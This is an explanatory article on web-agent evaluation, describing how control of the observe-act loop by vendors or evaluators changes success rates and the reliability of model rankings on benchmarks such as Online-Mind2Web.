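# Vendor-run and evaluator-run loops in web-agent evaluation: how control of the interaction loop changes the score

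## The observe-act loop and who can run it

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser so that it can carry out tasks on websites, such as filling in a form, comparing prices or booking a room. The model only takes in text and images and produces text, so other software has to show it the page, read its reply as an instruction ("click here"), perform the click and show it the result. This cycle is the observe-act loop, and the software that runs it is the harness, which many papers call a "scaffold".

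Researchers evaluate web agents by giving them a fixed list of tasks and counting how many they complete. The success rate usually appears in a table beside the model's name, although a model needs a harness to complete any web task. In some evaluations the model's vendor supplies the harness, and in others the evaluator writes or chooses one. The same model can finish a task in one harness and fail it in another.

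### Two turns of the loop

Suppose the task is to find a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for tonight. The harness opens a browser at a booking site and captures the page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields that browsers build for screen readers. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, a research platform that supplies both, along with the page's code and a list of open tabs. Each agent's programmer chooses which of these reach the model and in what form.

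Next the harness builds the model's input from the task, general instructions, the list of actions the model may request, and the captured page. The model replies by requesting actions, such as clicking the destination field, typing "Lisbon", and then pressing Enter. Some interfaces allow one action per reply and others allow several.

The harness now has to turn the request into real input. In Google's computer-use guide, for instance, the model gives positions on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 units, whatever the size of the window. A click at (450, 120) in a window of 1440 by 900 pixels therefore belongs 648 pixels across and 108 down. If the harness gets the conversion wrong, the click misses, and the model receives the same feedback as if it had chosen the wrong position. The harness then performs the action, typically through Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code. It waits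 for the page to settle and captures it again, which completes the first turn.

On the second turn, the model receives the page of search results and either a full record of the first turn or a summary, depending on the harness. It requests a click on the "free cancellation" filter, but the click fails because a cookie banner covers the filter. BrowserGym includes the browser's error message in the next observation, so the model has a chance to close the banner before trying again. Another harness might repeat the click automatically, and a third might send a new screenshot without mentioning the failure. The three attempts can then proceed differently, even with the same model and website.

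At the end of each turn, the harness also checks whether to stop. The sample loop in Anthropic's documentation page *Computer use tool* stops when the model replies without requesting any action or when the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. Neither has happened yet in the hotel search, so the loop continues until, some turns later, the model replies with the name and price of a room and requests no further action. The harness treats this reply as the answer, ends the attempt, and passes the trajectory (the full record of pages, actions and messages) to a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model.

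### The three jobs of a harness

The hotel search shows the harness doing three things: it builds the model's context, it executes the model's actions, and it ends the attempt. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, write this as a triple of procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. From an initial state $s_0$, three steps repeat for as long as the stopping rule $T_h$ returns 0:

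1. The harness selects the context that the model will receive, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$.
2. The model $m$ replies with an action drawn from its distribution of possible replies, $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$.
3. The harness applies $U_h$, which carries out the action on the task $x$, collects the new observation $o_t$ and updates the state to $s_{t+1}$.

The state $s_t$ is everything the system holds at step $t$: the history, the browser's condition, any plan, and the remaining budget. The model samples its reply from a distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

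Only the second step belongs to the model. Wang and colleagues therefore define an agent as the pair $(m, h)$, and the score applies to the pair's trajectory. Their definition of the harness includes the prompts, the tool format, the limits on output length and the rules for retrying. If the harness calls a model a second time to summarise old pages, that call falls under $U_h$.

Other definitions of a harness are stricter or more finely divided. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits the harness into six parts, with separate parts for stored state and verification. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires the software to select what the model sees according to the content of the task. Software that passes along the entire history, or cuts it only when space runs out, does not qualify, so a bare thirty-line sample loop would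 not count as a harness. The looser definition is more useful for measurement because even a bare loop affects the score.

De Macedo does clear up one confusion over terms. An "evaluation harness" is the program that goes through a list of tasks, starts an agent on each and collects the scores. This is an outer loop over tasks, while the observe-act loop runs inside each task. If an evaluation is said to have used an open-source harness, that may refer only to the outer program, and the vendor may still run the inner loop.

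### Four arrangements

Evaluators can obtain an inner loop in four ways, which differ in how much of the triple they control.

Evaluators have the most control with an open harness, whose code they can read, change and log. Examples include the open-source library Browser Use, the agents written for BrowserGym, and SeeAct, an academic web agent from early 2024. The evaluator controls all three procedures and can replace the model without changing the rest, as Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues did with six models. The evaluator still can't see what happens inside the vendor's API after a request arrives.

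In the second arrangement, the evaluator writes the loop but calls the vendor's computer-use tool, an API feature through which a model receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes in a fixed format. Anthropic's version offers 17 actions, such as left-clicking and zooming in on part of the screen, and the evaluator's program performs them. The evaluator therefore keeps $U_h$ and $T_h$. $C_h$ is shared, because the vendor defines the available actions and may add to the context. Anthropic's API, for example, inserts its own system prompt whenever the tool is present.

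The third arrangement is a reference implementation, sample loop code that the vendor publishes and the evaluator runs. Google and Anthropic both offer one with a ready-to-start sandboxed environment, and OpenAI has a sample app with local test tasks. The evaluator can edit every line, but in practice people edit only what they notice. Even short documentation samples contain choices that are easy to miss. The loop in Anthropic's guide allows ten rounds by default, and one in OpenAI's computer-use guide allows twenty responses. An evaluator who copies both gives the two models different step budgets without deciding to.

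The fourth arrangement is the vendor-run loop. The vendor's SDK (software development kit), agent program or finished product runs the whole cycle, and the evaluator supplies little more than the task. With Amazon's Nova Act, for example, a programmer passes one plain-language instruction to a function named act(), and the call runs as many turns as the job takes. AWS's *What is Amazon Nova Act?* presents this as a benefit because customers don't have to set up an agent loop. It also attributes the product's reliability to training the model together with the software that directs it and operates the browser. An evaluator who ran the model in a different loop would be testing a system that Amazon doesn't sell.

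Finished products can also restrict the evidence evaluators receive. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested three open harnesses alongside two versions of Claude's computer use and OpenAI's Operator, a browsing product. Operator did not expose the model's intermediate reasoning, and SeeAct returned no final answer, so the team had to design an automatic grader that worked from the task, the screenshots and the list of actions instead.

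### What "SDK" can mean

Readers cannot tell from the term "SDK" alone which of these arrangements an evaluator has used. De Macedo treats an SDK as a set of parts from which a developer assembles a loop, and a library that already provides the closed loop as a harness, but vendors use "SDK" for both.

Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* lists two options for developers. The Client SDK gives direct access to the API, and the developer either writes the loop or uses an optional "tool runner" to run it. The Agent SDK is a library that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program, including its loop. Similarly, OpenAI's comparison of its agent runtimes describes the Agents SDK as an option for developers who want to "control the agent loop" in their application, but explains that the SDK's runner handles that loop. OpenAI's ordinary client library now also includes a toolset that runs the loop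 itself. The evaluator only writes a "driver", the code that takes the screenshots and performs the clicks, and sets the maximum number of steps.

A more reliable way to tell who runs the loop in any set-up is to ask whose code makes the next call to the model after an action. Where that code runs also matters, but it is a separate question.

| Offering | Whose code repeats the loop | Where that code runs |
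|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API with custom tools | The evaluator's | The evaluator's machine |
| OpenAI client library with its computer toolset | OpenAI's | The evaluator's machine |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenAI's | The evaluator's machine |
| OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI's | OpenAI's servers |
| Anthropic Client SDK | The evaluator's, or Anthropic's with the tool runner | The evaluator's machine |
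| Anthropic Agent SDK | Anthropic's | The evaluator's machine |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Anthropic's | Anthropic's servers |

Some of these offerings suit web tasks better than others. For example, Anthropic's computer-use tool does not currently work in Managed Agents. The first row needs a qualification. The Responses API hands control back after each request when a developer supplies custom tools, but according to OpenAI's engineering account of the API, it can also run the loop itself for tools that OpenAI hosts. One call from the evaluator's program may then cover several rounds on OpenAI's side.

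Publishing a harness's code doesn't guarantee that evaluators can control it either. OpenAI launched the Agents API in September 2026 on top of Codex, its agent harness, whose source code is public. But OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says that "OpenAI hosts and maintains the harness", and the company keeps improving it alongside its models. OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation lists sessions, orchestration, recovery and the compaction of long histories among the things the company manages. An evaluator can study the repository and still be unable to change the copy that produced the score. Running Codex from that repository on one's own machine would be a different arrangement, though a results table might use the same name for both.

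The names of open tools can be misleading in the same way. OpenAI's guide describes how to use Browser Use as the driver beneath OpenAI's own loop, so "We used Browser Use" could mean that an open harness ran the loop, or that a vendor ran it and Browser Use carried out the actions.

### The benchmarks

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, sorted into three levels by the number of steps a human annotator needed. *WebVoyager* (2024) introduced an agent and a benchmark, both called WebVoyager. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, including Amazon and Google Maps. Its tasks are easier than Online-Mind2Web's, since Xue and colleagues found that a program that only searched Google and opened a result could complete about half of a sample of 100.

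According to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), REAL replaces live sites with simulated copies of eleven websites, which behave identically on every run. The paper says REAL grades attempts by checking the final state of the site and, for open questions, by using a model with a rubric. *WAREX* (2025), which used all 112 of REAL's tasks, names imitations of Amazon and Uber among the copies.

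The choice between live sites and copies affects any comparison of loops. Live sites change, and some block automated visitors. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports results on only 536 of the WebVoyager tasks and 280 of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, after removing tasks that had become impossible or outdated and sites that blocked the researchers' network. It warns that its figures are not comparable with those for the full sets. Two evaluators can therefore report scores on the same live benchmark without having run the same test, even if they used the same harness.

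The other two benchmarks also depend on an observe-act loop, but with a desktop or a game grid in place of the web page. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected edition of OSWorld, which sets tasks across a whole desktop computer, including office programs, file managers and a browser. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

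## Choosing what the score should describe: the model or the whole system

Some readers of a web-agent score want to know about the whole system, meaning one model in one harness, and others want to know about the model alone. A travel company that wants to buy an agent to book hotels needs to know how often the model succeeds with the vendor's software, because that is what the company will use. A researcher who studies whether models are getting better at using websites needs a result that would still hold if someone ran the same models in other software. An evaluator has to choose between measuring the system and measuring the model before running anything, because the two require different experiments.

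### The case for each aim

The argument for scoring the whole system is that customers use the model and its software together. With a product such as Nova Act, they pay partly for a good fit between the two, so an evaluator who removed the benefit of that fit would understate how well the product works. A buyer who already has a harness also wants a system score, but for the vendor's model in that harness, which the vendor-run loop doesn't measure.

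A system score goes out of date when the vendor changes its software, even if the model stays the same. It also doesn't show why the system did well, so a developer who plans to build a new product around the model can't tell how much of the performance will carry over.

One reason to score the model rather than the whole system is that a harness can do much of the task itself. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from a simulated data service designed to return errors and duplicates. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result, which left the model little to decide. On one task, seven models submitted identical data and got perfect accuracy scores. The team then ran the same task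 in a slimmer harness that left these decisions to the models. Four models still scored 1.0, GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero.

Zhang and colleagues derive from this the rule that a benchmark can support a claim about models only if the harness leaves the model every decision the benchmark is meant to test. Otherwise, under their rule, the evaluator should either give those decisions back to the model or relabel the score as a system score.

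Even when the harness gives decisions back to the model, the score still depends on the harness. Llama-3.3-70B could retrieve most of the records when the harness wrote the final file, but it submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself. Its score of zero therefore partly reflects a failure to copy data, a step many real products would handle in code. A thin harness favours models that are good at the tasks it leaves to them, while models that benefit most from the specific help a thick harness provides have an advantage there.

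Researchers can instead run each model in several harnesses and look for differences between models that persist across them. This avoids the need for a neutral harness, but someone still has to decide which harnesses to include. Vendors could object that an average over other people's software doesn't reflect how most customers will use their models. An evaluator with enough money can publish separate scores for the model and the whole system, as ARC Prize does for ARC-AGI-3.

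### A ranking that reverses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest web example of how much the choice matters. The project (HAL) tested models on nine benchmarks and used two harnesses for Online-Mind2Web: SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser Use, which controls the browser through Playwright. Its leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists the following success rates for two of the models on the benchmark's 300 tasks.

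| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use | SeeAct minus Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 42.33% | 32.00% | +10.33 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.67% | 40.00% | −3.33 points |
| GPT-5 minus Sonnet 4 | +5.67 points | −8.00 points | 13.67 points |

GPT-5 looks like the better web model in the SeeAct column but the worse one in the Browser Use column.

To see what is going on, it helps to split each score into parts. Write $S(m,h)$ for the success rate of model $m$ in harness $h$:

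$$S(m,h) = \mu + M_m + H_h + I_{mh} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how much better or worse the model does than average across harnesses, and $H_h$ is how much the harness raises or lowers every model's score. The last systematic term, $I_{mh}$, is the model-harness interaction, which is how much pairing this model with this harness raises or lowers the score beyond their separate effects.

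If there were no interaction and no noise, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 would gain or lose the same number of points when moved from one harness to the other. The size of the departure from this is

$$(42.33 - 32.00) - (36.67 - 40.00) = 13.67 \text{ points}$$

or 41 tasks out of 300. The subtraction cancels $\mu$, both models' general ability and both harnesses' general quality, so only interaction and noise remain.

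For a buyer, the interaction between model and harness is part of what the evaluation should measure. If GPT-5 works unusually well in SeeAct, a company that deploys the two together will get that benefit across its tasks. For a researcher ranking models, the same interaction is error, because testing only in SeeAct would credit GPT-5 with a lead that disappears in Browser Use. Using the same harness for both models would not prevent this mistake. It cancels $H_h$, which raises or lowers both models' scores equally, but leaves the difference between their interactions with the harness.

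Buyers would also care about cost, which also depends on the pair. Kapoor and colleagues report that running the whole benchmark cost $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 for Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, although the two scores were about two points apart. In October 2026 the team posted a notice that a logging fault had doubled the reported costs of some entries, so the true ratio between these two costs could be anywhere from about 5 to 18, instead of the published 9.

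### How much weight the example can bear

Each of the four success rates comes from a single run. If they were independent samples, the interaction effect would have a standard error of about 5.6 points and a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 25 points. This calculation ignores any changes to the websites between runs. Picking two models from a longer list because they make a striking pair also tends to select a contrast that chance has exaggerated.

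The rest of the list makes chance a less likely explanation. Ten models have scores in both harnesses, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

| Model and reasoning setting | SeeAct | Browser Use | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 42.33% | 32.00% | +10.33 |
| o3, medium | 39.00% | 29.00% | +10.00 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.00% | 20.00% | +12.00 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.67% | 18.33% | +13.33 |
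| GPT-4.1 | 30.33% | 36.33% | −6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.67% | 40.00% | −3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.67% | 39.33% | −2.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.33% | 38.33% | −10.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.33% | 39.33% | −9.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.67% | 29.00% | −2.33 |

Averaged over the ten entries, SeeAct scores 33.4 percent and Browser Use 32.2 percent, so neither harness is clearly better overall. But the order of the models changes almost completely, which the averages don't show. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-5 falls from first place in SeeAct to sixth in Browser Use.

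Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude models do better in Browser Use and OpenAI models do better in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, and the only OpenAI model in the table that isn't a reasoning model. That may help explain the pattern, but the harnesses differ in too many ways for these runs to isolate a cause.

SeeAct and Browser Use are open harnesses, and neither comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The example is evidence that the choice of harness affects scores, but it can't show whether vendor-run loops raise or lower them. The models are also from 2025, and the team has paused adding newer ones.

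### Measuring reliability for systems and for models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for the same problem across many more models and benchmarks. Their main data are 29,923 attempts from HAL, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses. As a check, they added attempts by nine models in four harnesses on the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 other evaluations. They used only the 13 evaluations that supplied at least three tasks, which brought the total to 22 benchmarks.

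The analysis used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing for measuring how much a student's mark depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. Here, the models correspond to the students and the harnesses to the examiners.

Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so Hardy and colleagues model the probability of success $p$ on its log-odds scale. In slightly simplified notation, for model $m$ attempting task $t$ in harness $h$:

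$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + T_t + M_m + H_h + (TM)_{tm} + (TH)_{th} + (MH)_{mh}$$

The terms $T_t$, $M_m$ and $H_h$ describe how easy the task is, how good the model is and how helpful the harness is. The paired terms describe a model that is unusually good at one task, a harness that suits one task, and a model that suits one harness. The team estimates a variance for each kind of term. If $\sigma^2_M$ is large, some models are much better than others across tasks and harnesses. If $\sigma^2_{MH}$ is large, different models suit different harnesses. A leftover variance, $\sigma^2_e$, covers chance and anything specific to one model on one task in one harness. The data contain few repeated attempts, so the analysis can't separate chance from these specific effects.

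Reliability is then the share of the variance that counts as signal. It runs from 0, where a ranking reflects only error, to 1, where another sample of conditions would give the same ranking. For ranking systems on $n_T$ tasks, it is

$$R_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_H + \sigma^2_{MH}}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_H + \sigma^2_{MH} + (\sigma^2_{TM} + \sigma^2_{TH} + \sigma^2_e)/n_T}$$

For ranking models on $n_T$ tasks in $n_H$ harnesses, it is

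$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{TM}/n_T + \sigma^2_{MH}/n_H + \sigma^2_e/(n_T n_H)}$$

The interaction $\sigma^2_{MH}$ appears in the numerator for systems, as signal, but only in the denominator for models, as error. The harness's general effect, $\sigma^2_H$, drops out of the formula for models because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their order.

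On the nine HAL benchmarks, the reliability of rankings ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. The table covers three benchmarks that involve web browsing. It also includes CORE-Bench Hard, on which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, because it has the highest reliability for models.

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models with unlimited tasks |
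|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

For a buyer, the 0.974 means that a new set of 300 similar tasks would probably put the same model-harness pairs in nearly the same order. That order may not hold after an update to a model or harness. A researcher who wants to rank the models separately from their harnesses can learn very little from the same attempts.

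A reliable ranking doesn't make the percentages reliable. If an evaluator swaps in a harness that lowers every score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that had barely met a required success rate now misses it. Hardy and colleagues calculate a separate reliability for the scores, which counts such shared shifts as error. It was lower than the ranking's reliability on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero even as the number of tasks grew. Someone who needs to know whether a model can complete 40 percent of web tasks therefore needs stronger evidence than someone who only needs to know which model is better.

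### Would another harness give the same order?

Hardy and colleagues also calculate what they call inter-scaffold reliability. This is the expected agreement between the model rankings from two randomly chosen harnesses, when both run the same tasks:

$$R_{\text{between}} = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{TM}/n_T}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{TM}/n_T + \sigma^2_{MH} + \sigma^2_e/n_T}$$

It is like testing whether two examiners would rank the same students in the same order. A model's strength on particular tasks counts as signal here because both harnesses run the same tasks.

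CORE-Bench Hard has the highest value, 0.852, and Online-Mind2Web the lowest, 0.151. The difference fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that the harness built for CORE-Bench Hard beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. A harness that helps most models can raise their scores without changing their order much. On Online-Mind2Web, the two harnesses help different models.

The figure of 0.151 is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.004, which would mean the two rankings are practically unrelated, to 0.577, which would mean moderate agreement. The estimate rests on 13 models and only two harnesses, and three of the models were tested in just one harness. It supports the conclusion that relying on a ranking from one harness is unsafe on this benchmark, but it is too imprecise to show how unsafe.

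Harnesses also affect which tasks get solved. In the combined HAL data, Hardy and colleagues find an 84 percent probability that tasks vary more in which harness suits them than in which model does. Two harnesses can therefore reach the same success rate by completing different tasks. A buyer who mostly needs one kind of task done, such as filling in forms, should check the results for that kind before relying on the overall success rate.

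### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

The usual remedy for a noisy benchmark is to add tasks. In the formula for models, this shrinks the two error terms that $n_T$ divides, but it does nothing to $\sigma^2_{MH}/n_H$. With unlimited tasks, reliability approaches a ceiling:

$$\lim_{n_T \to \infty} R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MH}/n_H}$$

Suppose an evaluator has tested GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 only in SeeAct. More tasks would measure the difference between the two models in SeeAct more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether that difference holds in Browser Use. This is why unlimited tasks would raise the reliability on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest such gain across the nine benchmarks would be 0.097.

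Adding harnesses helps much more. Hardy and colleagues publish average variance shares for Online-Mind2Web, which allow a rough comparison. Models account for 0.9 percent of the variance, the model-harness interaction for 2.9 percent, the model-task interaction for 2.3 percent and the residual for 31.9 percent. Differences in task difficulty account for most of the rest. Putting these shares into the formula gives the following results.

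| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability for ranking models |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 harness | 300 | 0.23 |
| 600 tasks, 1 harness | 600 | 0.23 |
| 150 tasks, 2 harnesses | 300 | 0.36 |
| 300 tasks, 2 harnesses | 600 | 0.37 |
| 300 tasks, 5 harnesses | 1,500 | 0.60 |

The starting value is 0.23 rather than 0.148 because the calculation uses average shares, while the published figure is the middle of a wide, lopsided range of estimates. The exact values matter less than the comparison between designs. Doubling the tasks barely changes the value, but splitting the same 300 attempts between two harnesses clearly improves it. Even with five harnesses, much of the ranking remains uncertain because the models in this sample differ so little.

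Researchers who want to rank models on agent tasks in general can also spread their tasks over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 on a single benchmark to 0.75 across all nine, with the same number of tasks. Their estimates of model ability also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than plain average scores did, although the samples were too small to establish an advantage on any one of the four. Spreading tasks this way is less useful for ranking models on web tasks, because most of the nine benchmarks test something else.

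### How far these estimates reach

The low reliability for models partly reflects which models are in the sample. When the models have similar ability, $\sigma^2_M$ is small and the harness can easily change their order. Adding much weaker models would raise the reliability, even with the same tasks and harnesses. The 0.148 therefore applies to Online-Mind2Web as a test of these 13 models, and it could be higher or lower for the models of late 2026.

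Most of the HAL benchmarks have only two harnesses and none has more than three. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on a single benchmark. One of them, an agent for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, had examples from the test in its prompts, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results. The agent is still in the list of harnesses that Hardy and colleagues analysed, which could distort their τ-bench figures and, to a lesser extent, those that combine all nine benchmarks. The separate estimates for Online-Mind2Web don't depend on this agent.

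Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran three models in the four harnesses that τ-bench provides. Changing only the harness moved one model's average reward by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But with 15 tasks per combination and one attempt at each, chance alone could produce differences of about this size.

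Testing more harnesses doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of reliability if there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar analysis of safety scores, covering every combination of five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks. The estimated reliability for ranking models was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so five models can establish little about reliability even in a complete design. The result is not further evidence of a large harness effect, because the main source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

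### When each model runs in its own vendor's loop

Of the 13 harnesses in the HAL data, only Claude Code comes from the vendor of a tested model, and it appears only on CORE-Bench Hard. The variance estimates therefore don't establish how much vendor-run loops change scores on web tasks, but the formulas do show what a comparison between such loops can measure.

Suppose an evaluator runs vendor A's model in A's loop and vendor B's model in B's loop. Leaving noise aside, the difference between the two scores is

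$$S(A,a) - S(B,b) = (M_A - M_B) + (H_a - H_b) + (I_{Aa} - I_{Bb})$$

A buyer choosing between the two products wants this total, but a researcher wants only $M_A - M_B$, which no statistical method can extract from these two scores. If A's product leads by ten points, the entire lead could come from the model, the loop or the fit between them. More tasks or more runs would measure the lead more precisely but wouldn't show how much each contributed.

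Hardy and colleagues give the general condition that data must meet to support a common ranking of models. If one draws a line between each model and every harness it has run in, the lines must connect all the models into one network. When each model runs only in its own vendor's loop, each model and its loop form a separate pair. Adding a third vendor with its own model and loop only adds another pair.

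If the evaluator runs both models in one open harness, $H_h$ cancels when their scores are compared. The difference still includes each model's interaction with that harness, so adding a second open harness is more useful than adding more tasks. If the vendors' terms or software prevent the use of a shared harness, the evaluator can still publish a sound comparison of products, provided each row of the results lists both the model and the harness.

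## What each vendor's software decides for the evaluator

Naming the harness beside a score helps readers only if they can find out what the harness did. Eight questions cover most of this: who runs the loop, who writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task), who performs the actions, who handles failed calls, who shortens a long history, who decides when to stop or ask the user something, what the evaluator can log, and whether the evaluator can keep the software on one version. The answers differ between vendors and between products from the same vendor.

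### One published loop in code order

OpenAI's computer-use guide contains a short Python function, run_computer_use, that runs a complete loop on the evaluator's machine. The model writes small scripts instead of returning clicks, and the evaluator's program passes the scripts to a sandbox. The scripts use PyAutoGUI, a Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI recommends this method for GPT-6 Astra and keeps its computer-use tool as an alternative.

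The function goes through these steps:

1. It creates an API client and defines one tool, exec_py, which runs Python on a desktop that stays open between calls. There is no system prompt. The tool's description does part of that job, because it includes advice to inspect the screen before acting and to check it again after a short group of actions.
2. It sends OpenAI the task and the tool definition. From the second round on, it sends the tool definition again, along with the newest results and the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers supply the rest of the conversation.
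3. If the response comes back incomplete, the function stops with an error.
4. If the response contains a message and no script, the function prints the message as the answer and ends. It makes an exception for messages labelled as commentary. After one of those, it sends another request with nothing new in it.
5. If this was the twentieth response, the function stops with an error.
6. Otherwise it sends each script to the sandbox, collects the text and screenshots that come back, and attaches them to the matching call.
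7. It saves the new response ID and returns to step 2.

The function checks the limit (step 5) before it runs the script (step 6), so a script in the twentieth response never runs. The model gets at most 19 rounds of action and needs the last response for its answer. Commentary also uses up responses. But one script can contain a loop and dozens of clicks, so the limit is a poor guide to how many actions the model can take.

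Step 4 treats a question from the model as its final answer, so the attempt ends if the model asks which of two hotels the user prefers. OpenAI advises developers in its integration recipes to pass such questions to the user before continuing, but the sample loop does not include this step, and developers who want it would have to add it themselves.

The function in step 3 creates its client without setting the number of retries, so the client library's default applies. Another example in the same guide sets the number to zero. An evaluator who wants to count every call has to set this number explicitly.

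The evaluator must also supply the code that connects the loop to a sandbox. OpenAI publishes an adapter for this, which asks a person to type "yes" before each script runs. After any other reply, the model receives a message that the user declined. The adapter stops waiting for the sandbox after 30 seconds but doesn't stop the script, which may keep changing the page.

OpenAI also publishes this loop in JavaScript, with two differences that affect a test. That version controls a browser through Playwright instead of a whole desktop, and it sets the model's reasoning effort to "low", while the Python version leaves it at the default. Two teams could both report using OpenAI's sample loop but have run the model at different reasoning settings.

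### Other loops that the evaluator can edit

With Anthropic's sample loop, the evaluator's program also repeats the cycle and performs the actions, but the API adds Anthropic's own system prompt and shrinks large screenshots before the model sees them. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives the limits for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A screenshot of 1440 by 900 pixels, a size at which OpenAI reports strong performance, has about 1.3 million pixels and exceeds the second limit. If an evaluator sends that screenshot to both vendors, the two models therefore see different images. Anthropic advises developers to shrink screenshots themselves, which puts the step in code that the evaluator can read.

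Google's reference agent allows more changes to the list of actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes the changes the company made for its own tests. Online-Mind2Web requires agents to stay on the starting site, so the team used a parameter to remove the "search" and "navigate" actions and deleted every sentence about them from the system instruction. For AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android phone tasks, the team removed eight actions, added three and wrote a new system prompt.

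The team also ran Claude's computer-use tool on AndroidWorld, but handled unwanted actions differently there, listing eleven of them in the prompt and telling the model not to use them. A model can still request a forbidden action and waste a step, so the two set-ups weren't equivalent, even though the team matched them in other respects. Google DeepMind published both prompts.

The table below compares the three published loops. "Visible in the code" means the evaluator can read and change the behaviour in the published program.

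| Question | OpenAI's twenty-response loop | Anthropic's sample loop | Google's reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repeats the loop? | The evaluator's copy | The evaluator's copy | The evaluator's copy |
| Who writes the system prompt? | The evaluator, since the sample has none | The evaluator, with an addition by Anthropic's API | Google, but the evaluator can edit or replace it |
| Who performs the actions? | The evaluator's sandbox | The evaluator's program | A browser service that the evaluator chooses |
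| Who handles failed calls? | The loop stops with an error, after any retries by the client library | Visible in the code | Visible in the code |
| Who trims the history? | OpenAI stores it, and the loop trims nothing | Visible in the code | Visible in the code |
| Who decides to stop or ask? | The model, or the limit of twenty responses | The model, or the limit of ten rounds | Visible in the code |
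| What can the evaluator log? | Everything the program sends and receives | Everything the program sends and receives | Everything the program sends and receives |
| Can the evaluator fix the version? | Yes, for the loop | Yes, for the loop | Yes, for the loop |

### Loops that the vendor's software runs

When OpenAI's client library runs the loop, every action still passes through the evaluator's own driver code, which can log or refuse it. In OpenAI's example, the driver permits only one kind of click on one part of the page. The evaluator also chooses which version of the library to install. OpenAI's API can interrupt a run with a safety check, which stops the sample program unless the developer has added a way for a person to approve the check.

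The Agents API moves the loop to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes three parts: the harness, which calls the model and its tools; the environment, where commands run; and the evaluator's application, which submits tasks and receives events. Evaluators can provide the environment on their own machines, but a small program called an executor takes commands directly from OpenAI's harness, so the evaluators' code still doesn't come between the model and the action.

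Evaluators who need to see each action before it happens can provide the browser's controls as function tools instead. The harness then sends every call to the evaluator's application and waits for the result. If the application crashes, the agent may keep waiting, and an evaluator could mistakenly record this as a model failure.

The record of a run is detailed but incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, evaluators can follow a live stream of events, retrieve saved items and export traces of the model's responses and tool calls. They can't tell whether the harness cut off a command's output, so they may not know exactly what the model read. Token counts can be missing or change later, and OpenAI warns that a missing count doesn't mean zero use, which matters to anyone comparing costs.

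The harness can also hand parts of a task to subagents, each with its own history and model calls. OpenAI's example configuration allows four at a time, so an evaluator who copies it is testing several agents.

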